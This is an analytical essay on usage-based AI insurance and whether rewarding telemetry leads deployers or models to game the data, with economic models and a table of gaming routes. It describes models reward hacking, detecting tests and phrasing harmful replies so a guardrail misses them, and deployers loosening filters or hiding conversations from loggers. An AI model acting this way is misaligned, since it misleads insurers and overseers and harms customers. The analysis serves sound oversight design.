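# Does rewarding good monitoring data from AI systems lead to gaming of the data?

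## How usage-based monitoring works and what counts as gaming it

The price of usage-based insurance depends on measured use or behaviour during the policy. Car insurers have sold it since the 2000s, using devices that record customers' mileage and driving behaviour. Insurers and regulators have begun to propose something similar for companies that run AI systems. The systems would automatically send records of their operation, known as telemetry, which would help determine what the company pays or is allowed to do. Such rewards could make AI systems safer or only make the records look better, depending on how companies improve their numbers.

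For example, a retailer might use an AI agent to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that runs the system in its operations. A different company, the model provider, trained the underlying model. A guardrail, software that sits between the agent and the customer, scores each draft reply for risk and blocks those above a threshold. The retailer's insurer receives a monthly count of blocked replies and lowers the premium when the count is low. This count is the monitored signal, the quantity on which the premium depends.

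Now suppose the count falls from 800 to 400. The table gives three changes at the retailer that could cause this. The figures are invented and assume that the guardrail initially catches four in five harmful drafts and never blocks a harmless one.

| Change at the retailer | Harmful drafts | Blocked replies in the log | Harmful replies that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
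| Engineers fix the agent, which now writes half as many harmful drafts | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Engineers loosen the threshold, and the guardrail now catches two in five | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Engineers move the hard conversations, the source of half the harmful drafts, to a channel with the same guardrail but no logger | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |

The insurer sees 400 in all three cases and gives the same discount. Customers receive half as many harmful replies as before if the engineers fixed the agent, three times as many if they loosened the threshold, and the same number if they moved the hard conversations.

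### Why insurers want the data

An insurer usually knows less about a customer's risks than the customer does. Suppose careful deployers cost an insurer $10,000 a year each in claims, careless ones cost $50,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. If it charges everyone $30,000, the careful deployers have a reason to leave. If they do, the average cost of the remaining customers rises, and the insurer has to raise its price. Economists call this adverse selection.

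Moral hazard concerns what customers do once they have cover. An uninsured deployer would happily spend $5,000 on reviewing transcripts to avoid $8,000 of expected losses. With an insurer paying for the losses, it has much less reason to bother. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts the danger but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where companies had too little incentive to take care in the first place, and puts the leading AI companies in that group. (Trout works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk.)

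Monitoring is meant to reduce both moral hazard and adverse selection. Chen and Jiang (2019) explain in *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market* that basing car insurance premiums on recorded driving gives drivers a reason to take care and lets the insurer estimate each driver's risk more accurately. It is less clear how serious adverse selection is in practice. In *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, Geyer, Kremslehner and Muermann (2020) found that combined data on distance, number of trips and speeding predicted risk, but they found no significant evidence that these factors affected how much cover people bought.

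Before tracking, car insurers relied on rough substitutes for driving data. Ben-Shahar, in *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, lists age, gender, marital status, credit scores and the customer's own statement of annual mileage, which insurers could not verify and customers could support by tampering with the odometer. In 2008 the American insurer Progressive introduced Snapshot, a device that records driving second by second, including sharp braking, rapid acceleration and night driving. Progressive found that drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73% more likely to have an accident. Hard braking predicts crashes largely because it is a sign of speeding and tailgating.

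Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a programme of this kind at a large American insurer, using data from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into the car for up to six months in return for an initial discount and the chance of a lower premium later. Drivers became 30% safer on average while monitored, as measured by their insurance claims, a reduction in moral hazard. That change explained 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. Much of the rest came from selection, because safer drivers were more likely to sign up.

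Insurers of AI agents have less information to work with. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the audit trail was thin and such agents do not behave the same way every time. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies whose premiums largely don't account for it.

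Cyber insurance is a partial precedent. Trout notes that cyber insurers used to depend on long annual questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously. Telemetry from AI systems would extend this practice. One problem is that the retailer in the example controls the guardrail, the threshold and the logger, whereas Progressive supplied the Snapshot device.

### What counts as gaming

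Gaming means improving the monitored signal without the safety gain it should indicate. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of performance targets in the English health service, similarly defines gaming as "reactive subversion", including both "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies.

Honest improvement is the easy contrast: the engineers fix the agent, and both the count and the harm go down. Luck is a little harder. The retailer may have a quiet month in which few customers ask anything difficult. Nobody has done anything to the signal, so this is not gaming, but the insurer gives away a discount all the same. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the measure M as the true goal G plus random noise:

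M = G + noise

Selecting the best values of M therefore selects for good luck as well as good performance, and this is true of any measure that isn't exact. As a rough guide, if chance accounts for half the variance in deployers' counts, a deployer that was 200 below the average this year should be only about 100 below it next year, even if its conduct doesn't change.

Fraud overlaps with gaming but differs from it because fraud requires deception. A deployer that deletes entries from its log has probably committed fraud, while one that loosens a threshold its contract never mentions has probably broken no rule, though its discount is just as undeserved. The definition of gaming also ignores motive. The retailer may have loosened the threshold for a respectable reason, such as customer complaints about needless refusals, but the count still fell without any gain in safety. This makes the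 term harsher than in ordinary speech, but an insurer that has only the count cannot infer motives from it, and the pricing error is the same either way.

There are five main routes to gaming a signal:

- *Displacement* moves effort or risk from what the insurer measures to what it does not. A deployer might tune its agent on the topics that the guardrail scores and stop checking the agent's refund decisions.
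- *Selective recording* keeps unfavourable periods or events out of the data, as when the retailer sends hard conversations through a channel with no logger.
- *Reclassification* changes the definition or label of an event so that it no longer counts. Loosening the guardrail's threshold does this, and so does relabelling a "blocked" reply as an "edited" one.
- *Test detection* means behaving better during a measurement than at other times. A model might recognise an insurer's standard test questions and answer them more carefully than it answers customers.
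- *Tampering* means falsifying the data or disabling the sensor, for example by deleting blocked replies from the log before the monthly upload.

The boundaries between these are not always clear. Bevan and Hood describe a case that a voter raised with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. The government had set a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, and in many places the local health trusts responded by refusing to book appointments any further ahead. This is closest to selective recording, because long waits disappeared from the figures when patients could no longer book that far ahead.

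The definition is hardest to apply when a deployer improves only the behaviour that the insurer measures, and that behaviour does matter. Suppose the insurer counts how many replies from a retailer's AI agent leak another customer's address. The retailer fixes the leaks, but the agent still promises refunds that the company does not owe. If the insurer lowered the premium only for leaks, this is not gaming, because the risk of leaks did fall. If it treated leaks as a symptom of general carelessness and lowered the premium for every kind of AI loss, it gave a discount for a larger safety gain than it got. That shortfall counts as gaming, even though the fix was worth making. If the engineers also gave up their checks on refunds to make time for fixing the leaks, there is displacement as well, and total risk may have gone up.

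So whether this counts as gaming depends on what the insurer took the signal to indicate, which the insurer should write down in advance. Hard braking is ambiguous in the same way. A driver can brake less hard by leaving more room, or by following just as closely and pressing the pedal more gently, but only leaving more room makes the driver safer.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who expect gaming usually cite one of two laws from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, recalls the origin of his in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks had begun to steer inflation by targeting a measure of the money supply, and each country chose the measure with the most stable relationship to incomes. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that an "observed statistical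 regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and it rested on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern later restated it in the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The psychologist Donald Campbell claimed, in the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce, that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is broader than Goodhart's claim because it covers the activity being measured as well as the measure. By Campbell's reasoning, a blocked-reply discount could leave the retailer's safety work worse than it was before. Campbell said his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one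 example, he compared Chicago's voting figures with its census figures. Jobs and money depended on the voting figures, which people distrusted despite elaborate safeguards. Little depended on the census figures, which were widely trusted even though they had few safeguards.

An insurer needs to know how much gaming to expect, how quickly it will develop and under what conditions, but neither law covers these. In the formal model in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), distortion grows with the weight that a prediction places on a signal and shrinks as manipulation becomes more expensive. The speed of gaming seems to depend on learning. In a public programme that Courty studied, a federal agency set performance measures, local managers learned how to game them, and the agency found out and rewrote the measures, which could start the cycle again. Bevan and Hood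 expect gaming to depend on motive and opportunity. Some of the managers they describe volunteer their own failures to the authorities, while others manipulate data whenever they have a reason and a chance. Honest managers may also become less honest over time, as they learn how honesty disadvantages them.

Strathern's version is too strong as a general rule. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study told its customers which kinds of driving it tracked and rewarded, so they had the motive and the information to improve their scores artificially. Their scores still predicted risk after the device came out of the car. The measure remained good even though it had become a target, at least over a few years and with a device that the insurer provided. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes attempts in machine learning to separate the cases where optimising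 a proxy serves the real goal from those where it does harm.

### Two parties who may game

The deployer and the model can each game an AI system's monitoring data independently, whereas with a car the driver is usually the only concern. The deployer has an obvious motive because it pays the premium, and it has the means because it sets thresholds, routes conversations and keeps logs.

A model pays no premium, but training can push it towards whatever raises its score. This is usually called reward hacking. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) gives two well-known examples. In one, a simulated boat trained to race learned to circle and collect bonus points without finishing. In the other, a robot trained to move fast learned to make itself very tall and fall over, which covered ground faster than walking.

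Something similar could happen at the retailer without anyone intending it. Suppose its engineers retrain the agent and reward it for a low blocked count. The agent may learn to give less harmful answers, or it may learn to phrase harmful answers so that the guardrail doesn't detect them. In the second case, the retailer would report a wrong count in good faith. Audits and the threat of losing cover can deter a deployer from gaming, but they help with this problem only if they lead the deployer or the model provider to change how it trains and tests the model.

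### What evidence would show gaming

Bevan and Hood describe four situations that look identical to a controller who sees only that an organisation appears to have met its targets. Performance may be good throughout, or good where the controller measures it and unacceptable elsewhere. The organisation may have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or it may have missed the target and hidden the failure by manipulating the data.

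Telling them apart requires other information, such as an outcome measure or an outside measurement. An outcome measure counts actual harm, such as crashes or paid claims. An outside measurement is data on the same quantity, gathered by someone the monitored party doesn't control. For the retailer, the outcome measure might be money lost to wrongly promised refunds, and the outside measurement might come from the insurer's staff posing as customers. If the blocked count halves and neither measure changes, gaming is a likely explanation, though over a short period it could also be luck.

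Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They estimate how closely a measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after rewards are attached to it. A weaker association afterwards indicates gaming. They found evidence of distortion in data from a public-sector organisation.

The test can miss gaming, and it can also suggest gaming where there is none. In the simplest version of Hennessy and Goodhart's model, everyone faces the same costs and inflates the signal by the same amount, so the correlation does not change even though every reported figure is false. If a reward instead brings the worst deployers up to the standard of the best, the real differences between deployers shrink, chance accounts for more of the remaining variation, and the correlation falls even though nobody has gamed anything.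 It is therefore safer to check whether average harm has fallen along with the average signal, as well as whether the two are still correlated.

Outcome measures have problems too, because people can distort them and serious harm is rare. Jin and Vasserman concentrated on liability claims, which involve another party, partly because drivers have almost complete discretion over whether to report a single-car accident. The drivers in their data each filed about 0.05 liability claims per six months, or one every ten years. At that rate, a standard power calculation suggests that a researcher would need roughly 3,000 drivers in each of two groups for six months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in claims, and more if claims cluster among a few bad drivers. Car insurers have that many customers, but an insurer with a few dozen AI deployers would have to rely mainly on outside measurement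 for some years.

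## What AI insurers and regulators propose to monitor

An insurer with few AI customers sees few claims, so it has to base its prices on other information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., July 2026) sets out a detailed plan for doing this with technical tests and telemetry. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and maintains a safety standard for them called AIUC-1. According to a disclosure in the paper, three authors are from AIUC, but the author list shows four out of 37. The others include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and of OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse every claim. The conflict of interest matters because the paper recommends frequent testing against a fast-changing standard, and of the four standards it compares, only AIUC-1 makes certification depend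 on reaching set scores in quarterly tests.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

Car insurers set prices largely from past claims. AI insurers have few of these, and Trout and colleagues explain why the record will stay patchy. Many lawsuits settle out of court, others take years, and public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever include costs. Some failures also lead to no claim because nobody notices them, as can happen when an agent keeps giving plausible wrong answers without crashing.

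The data also goes out of date quickly. The paper estimates that the length of tasks an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, and that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach an insurer's models. With a one-year delay, agents can handle tasks about eight times as long by the time the data arrives. Deployers also change their systems during a policy's term.

An industry average would hide large differences between systems. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from similarly capable models, the results varied greatly between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed.

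Insurers have previously priced a new technology despite having little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents happened about once every 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time had estimated once every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues attribute the insurers' better estimate partly to on-site inspections and the insurers' own engineers. This is encouraging for AI insurers, though a reactor changes much less between inspections than an AI agent does.

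### The premium formula

The paper sets out a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident, which insurers can estimate from incident data, the cost of similar human mistakes, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how badly it can fail. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Until there are enough claims to calculate it, the paper proposes using performance evaluations, which count failures in simulated ordinary work. Exposure is the amount of use. Ideally, the insurer would measure it from telemetry, such as the number of requests to the model, rather than guess it from the deployer's revenue.

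The other terms adjust that figure. System specification covers the design of the system and its safeguards. Sector covers the industry that uses it, since an error in financial services usually costs more than one in stock control. The accumulation loading allows for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders.

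In the earlier retailer example, with invented figures, an incident costs $5,000 and happens once in 100,000 conversations. The agent handles two million conversations a year, so the expected annual loss is $100,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 0.9 for the retail sector and 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $90,000. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $100,000.

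Telemetry would enter this calculation mainly through exposure and system specification. Exposure data measures use, like an odometer, and data on safeguards is closer to a record of hard braking. Both could be gamed. For example, if the retailer moves a quarter of its conversations to a second model provider that sends the insurer nothing, its measured exposure falls to 1.5 million and its premium to $75,000, even though customers have the same conversations. This would take little work because, according to Trout and colleagues, most application developers already keep a backup with another provider.

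The discounts for safeguards could also be large. The paper proposes that AI insurers match the premium differences in other lines of insurance. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reports, and cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security.

### From audits to telemetry

Trout and colleagues expect monitoring to develop in two stages. In the first, auditors would examine each deployer against a standard written for AI agents, checking its guardrails, working practices and legal policies. Testers would repeat the evaluations and red teaming often, for example every quarter, and auditors would repeat the full review every year. A deployer that failed would have time to fix the problem before a second round. If it didn't fix the problem, the insurer would adjust the premium or decline to renew.

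This is expensive, and the paper defends the expense partly as research. Insurers don't yet know which controls reduce losses or which tests predict claims. Before anyone had to argue about rewarding gentle braking, Progressive knew how much more often hard brakers crashed. Trout and colleagues give no comparable figure for any of the AI signals they list, so an insurer that used those signals to set prices now would be relying on judgement.

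The later stage would reduce the cost by taking data from companies that already hold it, namely cloud companies and model providers. The proposed data includes:

- which tools an agent calls, how often and in what order, and how often it takes high-impact actions such as payments
- the limits on how many requests the deployer may send, and how often it reaches them
- whether the provider's content filter is on, and how often the provider blocks a request
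- which version of the model the deployer uses, and how it structures the standing instructions
- whether the points at which a human should step in are triggering as designed
- aggregate data on outputs, which could show a customer-service agent drifting into financial advice.

The paper recommends that insurers use "telematic-like arrangements" to track how much AI their customers use. It suggests more tentatively that insurers also find out which safeguards are on and "potentially" how often they trigger. High-risk deployers would still have audits.

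In the retailer example, the retailer kept its own log and could delete blocked requests from it. Taking the data from the model provider would prevent that. The retailer would still choose which requests to send through that provider and, where the provider allows it, how to set the filter. The provider would also have an interest in favorable data, because cheaper insurance for its customers makes its model more attractive.

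Trout and colleagues say little about gaming. They warn that lawmakers could write an "easily gamed" standard into law, and they want evidence of compliance to be strong enough to expose attempts to game a standard. They also argue that underwriters encourage gaming when they select customers carelessly, and they list reward hacking among the ways agents fail. But they say nothing about the gaming of telemetry, such as what a deployer would do to its block frequency once its premium depended on it, which is surprising because their plan relies so heavily on telematics as a model.

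### What insurers already sell

For most companies the immediate change is the loss of cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests for them by April. Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies to fill the gap, Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. (Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk.)

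A small specialist market for AI insurance exists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world moves away from a model's training data. Armilla launched a liability policy backed by Lloyd's of London in April 2025, and AIUC announced itself that July. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, and Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

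These insurers learn about their customers in fairly traditional ways. CSIS describes Munich Re insuring a mortgage-screening tool that the insurer evaluated itself, and Beazley's underwriters asking structured questions about how a customer governs its AI. Insurers in this market cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Cyber insurers are still deciding basic questions, such as whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under their existing policies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

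Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, has gone further towards telemetry by announcing software connectors that collect data from customers' AI systems and feed a continuously updated score. Separate parts of the score cover what the customer's AI can reach and who oversees it; reliability, including how often the AI invents answers and how easily it can be manipulated; and governance, such as testing and access controls. Cowbell says the data will help its underwriters but gives no rule for how a change in the score would affect a premium.

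Cowbell also launched an AI agent in October 2026 that turns its ratings, alerts and security findings into a ranked list of actions for each policyholder (Hinton, 2026, *Cowbell Wants The Cyber Policy Out Of The Drawer*). The list is useful to customers that want to be safer, but if the ranking is based on the rating, it is equally useful to customers that only want a better rating.

Some insurers sell cover for AI losses, and at least one collects telemetry from AI systems, but premiums that change with the telemetry are still mostly a proposal. *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, an August 2026 article by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, describes pricing linked to performance or controls as something insurers "could explore". The firm expects monitoring to become a minimum condition first, so that a company without it gets less cover or none. It advises underwriters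 to judge how good the monitoring is as well as whether it exists.

### What the law requires

Regulators want some of the same data, but they threaten penalties where insurers would offer discounts. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that put them on the market, to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. They must use this data to check that the system still complies with the Act.

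The duty does not yet apply in practice. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so it should in practice start on the same dates.

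The American state laws instead cover developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A retailer that deploys someone else's model has no reporting duty under either law.

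### When a duty to report is a reason to record less

A company can only report what it knows about, so a duty to report makes knowledge more expensive. Suppose a company is deciding whether to record a certain kind of incident. Recording is worth it when

L + qF > R

where L is the value of what the company learns, q is the chance that an unrecorded incident comes out anyway, F is the penalty if it does, and R is the full cost of a report, including legal fees, lost customers and a higher premium.

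In an invented example, L is $50,000, F is $1 million and R is $200,000. If outsiders discover one in ten unrecorded incidents, the left side is $150,000, which is less than R, so the company saves money by not recording. If they discover one in five, the left side is $250,000 and recording saves money. The same law can produce more records at one company and fewer at another, depending on how likely outsiders are to find out.

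The penalty may also be smaller than it looks, because California's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and a company that never discovers one may not have broken the reporting duty. Article 72 is better designed in this respect because it requires companies to look for problems. The EU Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues point out that much of that information will go only to the authorities, so insurers won't be able to use it.

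Lawsuits add to R. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary scheme will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation. They cite evidence from cyber insurance of companies burying findings that a court might treat as proof of negligence. But a deployer that keeps poor records may struggle to prove its own claim when something goes wrong. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logging and over problems that the customer ignored despite their being visible in the telemetry. A deployer's lawyers could reasonably advise keeping more records because of the first risk, or fewer because of the second.

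### Six signals and how a deployer could game them

The table lists six signals that insurers have proposed or could easily adopt. Its entries are analysis of what a deployer could do, not reports of observed conduct.

| Signal | What it indicates when nobody is rewarded for it | Cheapest way to improve it without improving safety | Which direction is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate: the share of requests that a filter stops | How many attacks there are, mixed with how sensitive the filter is | Loosen the filter | Unclear without knowing the number of attacks |
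| Filter status: on or off | That the deployer takes some care | Switch the filter on at its weakest setting | On |
| Human override rate: the share of the agent's decisions that a reviewer changes | How often the agent is wrong, mixed with how attentive the reviewers are | Give reviewers less time per decision | Unclear without knowing the agent's error rate |
| Logged incidents | How much goes wrong, mixed with how hard the deployer looks | Narrow the definition of an incident | Down, if the deployer looks just as hard |
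| Drift alerts: warnings that behaviour has moved from a baseline | How much the system or its use has changed | Reset the baseline often | Unclear, since some changes are improvements |
| Periodic test scores | How well the system does on tasks like those in the test | Tune the system to the test | Up |

**Block rate.** An insurer that gives a discount for a low block rate (the share of all requests that a filter blocks) can reward the deployer that lets more harm through. For example, suppose two deployers each handle a million requests a month. One receives 10,000 harmful requests and its filter stops 90% of them, so it reports 9,000 blocks and lets 1,000 through. The other receives 2,000 and stops only 20%, so it gets the discount for reporting 400 blocks, although it lets 1,600 through. Rewarding a high rate is no better, because a deployer could send its own filter thousands of obviously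 harmful requests to raise its rate.

A deployer can also lower the count of blocked requests without loosening any filter. If it puts its own filter in front of the model provider's and blocks the same requests there, the provider records fewer blocks but customers are no safer.

**Filter status** is the easiest signal to read, but it may lose most of its value once insurers offer a discount for it. A deployer that switches on an optional filter without a discount is probably careful in other ways too. Once there is a discount, careless deployers also switch it on, so the insurer can no longer infer much from it about the rest of a deployer's conduct. This is not pure gaming, because the filter itself may still prevent some harm.

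**Human override rate.** Suppose an agent gets 5% of refund decisions wrong. Attentive reviewers who catch four in five of these errors override 4% of decisions. Overloaded reviewers who catch one in ten override 0.5%. The second rate is lower because supervision is worse, but an insurer could mistake it for a sign of a better agent. If the insurer rewarded a high rate instead, reviewers could make trivial edits to correct decisions. The override rate is probably the worst of the six measures to reward by itself, because a manager can improve it while believing that reviewers have become more efficient.

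**Logged incidents.** The number of logged incidents depends on reporting and detection as well as on how safe AI is. AIUC ran into this problem when it tried to measure whether AI was becoming safer, in an analysis included in Trout and colleagues' paper. Its index of public incidents, company disclosures and lawsuits roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues are cautious about this result, partly because the media may stop reporting familiar failures and partly because companies that spend more on detection find more violations.

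The same thing would happen at a single deployer. If 100 incidents occur and staff find 15, better investigators might find 60. The count would quadruple while the underlying risk stayed the same. If the premium rises with each logged incident, the deployer would pay more for insurance because it hired better investigators.

A drift detector compares recent behaviour with a baseline and raises an alert when the difference passes a set threshold. Suppose an agent refuses 10% of requests at launch, for good reasons, and the figure falls by half a percentage point every month. An alert set for a fall of two points goes off in the fourth month. If the deployer resets the baseline every month, the alert never goes off, and after a year the agent refuses only 4%. A deployer that has just upgraded its model does need a new baseline, so an auditor would find it hard to prove that frequent resets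 were made in bad faith.

A deployer may also have few alerts because its detector is insensitive, or many because it replaced a bad model with a good one. The insurer would learn more from what the deployer did after each alert than from the number of alerts, though a deployer could fill in that record carelessly too.

**Periodic test scores.** Test scores come closest to what the insurer wants to know, because a tester can count failures directly. But a deployer can still raise its score without making the agent safer. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, a deployer that runs the test ten times and submits the best result gains about three points on average. It could also submit an unusually cautious version of the agent and make it less cautious after the test. Trout and colleagues would allow time between a failed audit and the second round, which helps a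 deployer make repairs but also lets it fix only the examples it failed and not similar ones.

The signals also affect one another. Switching a filter on raises the block rate, so if an insurer gives one discount for having the filter on and another for a low block rate, deployers save the most by using the filter's weakest setting. Adding a test score would help if deployers kept the same setting during the test as at other times, because a weak filter should let more harmful answers through.

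## What economic theory predicts

A deployer that can game a signal may not do so, because gaming takes work, carries some risk of discovery, and is sometimes harder than making the system safer. Economists have studied this choice since at least the early 1990s, mostly for employees whose pay depends on measured performance. A small model captures much of their reasoning and shows which facts about AI telemetry matter most.

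### A model of a safety discount

The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An insurer cuts a deployer's premium by *w* for each point the deployer's safety score improves. The deployer can raise the score by *a* points through real safety work, which costs *a*²/2, and by *g* points through gaming, which costs *kg*²/2. Because of the squares, each extra point costs more than the one before. The constant *k* is the cost of gaming relative to real work, so at *k* = 4 the tenth gamed point costs four times as much as the tenth real one.

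The insurer sees only the total, a + g, so the deployer maximises

w(a + g) − a²/2 − kg²/2

One more real point costs a, and one more gamed point costs kg. The deployer continues with each until the next point costs as much as it earns, which gives a = w and g = w/k. The real share of the improvement is

a/(a + g) = k/(1 + k)

This is 80% when k is 4 and 20% when k is 0.25, whatever the size of the discount. Doubling w doubles both the real work and the gaming.

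The constant share follows from the cost formulas, and it would not hold if gaming had an upfront cost, such as building a second channel with no logger. The deployer earns w²/(2k) from gaming after running costs, so it builds the channel only if that amount exceeds the upfront cost. A trial with a small discount could therefore show no gaming even if the full scheme would lead to a lot of it.

So far gaming has been a waste of money but otherwise harmless. Suppose each gamed point also undoes d points of real safety. Net safety then changes by

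a − dg = w(1 − d/k)

When d is greater than k, this is negative, and the discount makes the system more dangerous. In the earlier retailer example, fixing the agent and loosening the guardrail's threshold reduced the blocked count by the same amount, but the fix prevented 100 harmful replies to customers, while the looser threshold let through an additional 400, so d is 4. An engineer can change a threshold in minutes, so k is probably far below 4, and a discount for a low blocked count would backfire. Moving hard conversations to an unlogged channel did not harm customers, so its d is zero.

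The last question is how large the discount should be. If a point of real safety is worth B, the combined gain to insurer and deployer is

Bw(1 − d/k) − w²/2 − w²/(2k)

The discount cancels out because it only moves money between them. The gain is largest at w = B(k − d)/(k + 1), or at w = 0 if that is negative. The table uses a discount of 10 per point, d = 0.5 and B = 20, with money in thousands of dollars.

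| Relative cost of gaming, k | Real points | Gamed points | Real share | Net change in safety | Best discount per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 80% | +8.75 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% | +5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 40 | 20% | −10 | 0 |

The score improves most in the last row, where the deployer has become less safe.

### Work that the signal leaves out

The model resembles a case in a footnote of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). If an employee can manipulate a performance measure and wastes resources doing so, the employer should weigh that waste against the real work the incentive produces. The paper is mainly about how tasks that compete for the same person's time displace one another.

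In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much attention he pays to detail. He is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between the two. If she offers a bonus for finishing on time, he spends all his hours on that and none on detail. If work done with no attention to detail is worthless to her, the best contract has no bonus, even if she can measure punctuality perfectly and he doesn't mind financial risk.

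Those assumptions are extreme, since few tasks compete so completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. When the measure is exact, it reduces to

best reward = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × amount displaced)

Suppose a retailer's engineers can either prevent leaks of customers' addresses, which the insurer measures, or check the refunds that the AI agent promises, which it doesn't. A unit of leak prevention is worth $1,000, a unit of refund checking is worth $3,000, and each extra unit of leak prevention displaces half a unit of refund checking. The formula gives $1,000 − $1,500 = −$500, so the insurer shouldn't reward leak prevention, even though it is useful. If work on one problem instead made the other easier to fix, as better logging might, the insurer should pay more for leak prevention than it is worth by itself.

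Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer keep the same measure but put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only for the first. A discount for preventing leaks would be safer at a retailer where separate staff check refunds. The insurer doesn't assign the retailer's staff, but it could make this separation a condition of cover.

George Baker's 1992 work on distorted performance measures concerns an agent who decides what to do after learning something the employer can't see. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the measure gives effort the wrong weight in different circumstances, so the agent works hard in the wrong ones, and the employer's best response is a weaker incentive. The blocked count has this fault because it gives the same weight to a rude reply about a late parcel as to a reply that reveals a customer's medical condition.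 If the retailer knows that rude replies are cheaper to prevent, it will prevent those, and it needn't deceive anyone to do so.

### How much weight to put on the data

An insurer might want to use telemetry only to identify risky deployers, not to change their behaviour. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* and conclude that the insurer should still give the data less weight than its accuracy alone would justify.

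In their model, each person has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The designer, here the insurer, sees the data x and makes an estimate, which in the simplest case is a weight β multiplied by x plus a constant. People respond to the weight, so the data become

x = η + mβγ

where m is how easily anyone can manipulate the data. If everyone had the same γ, the insurer could simply subtract the gaming. The trouble comes from differences in γ, because a high score may then come from a safe deployer or from a skilled gamer. A larger β makes this confusion worse.

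Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m is 1, and quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. An insurer that had only ever seen honest data would use a weight of 1. If it kept re-estimating the weight as people responded, it would settle at about 0.68. The best weight is lower, about 0.59. Because 0.68 is the weight that best fits the data the insurer has, lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, but it reduces gaming enough to make the data noticeably better.

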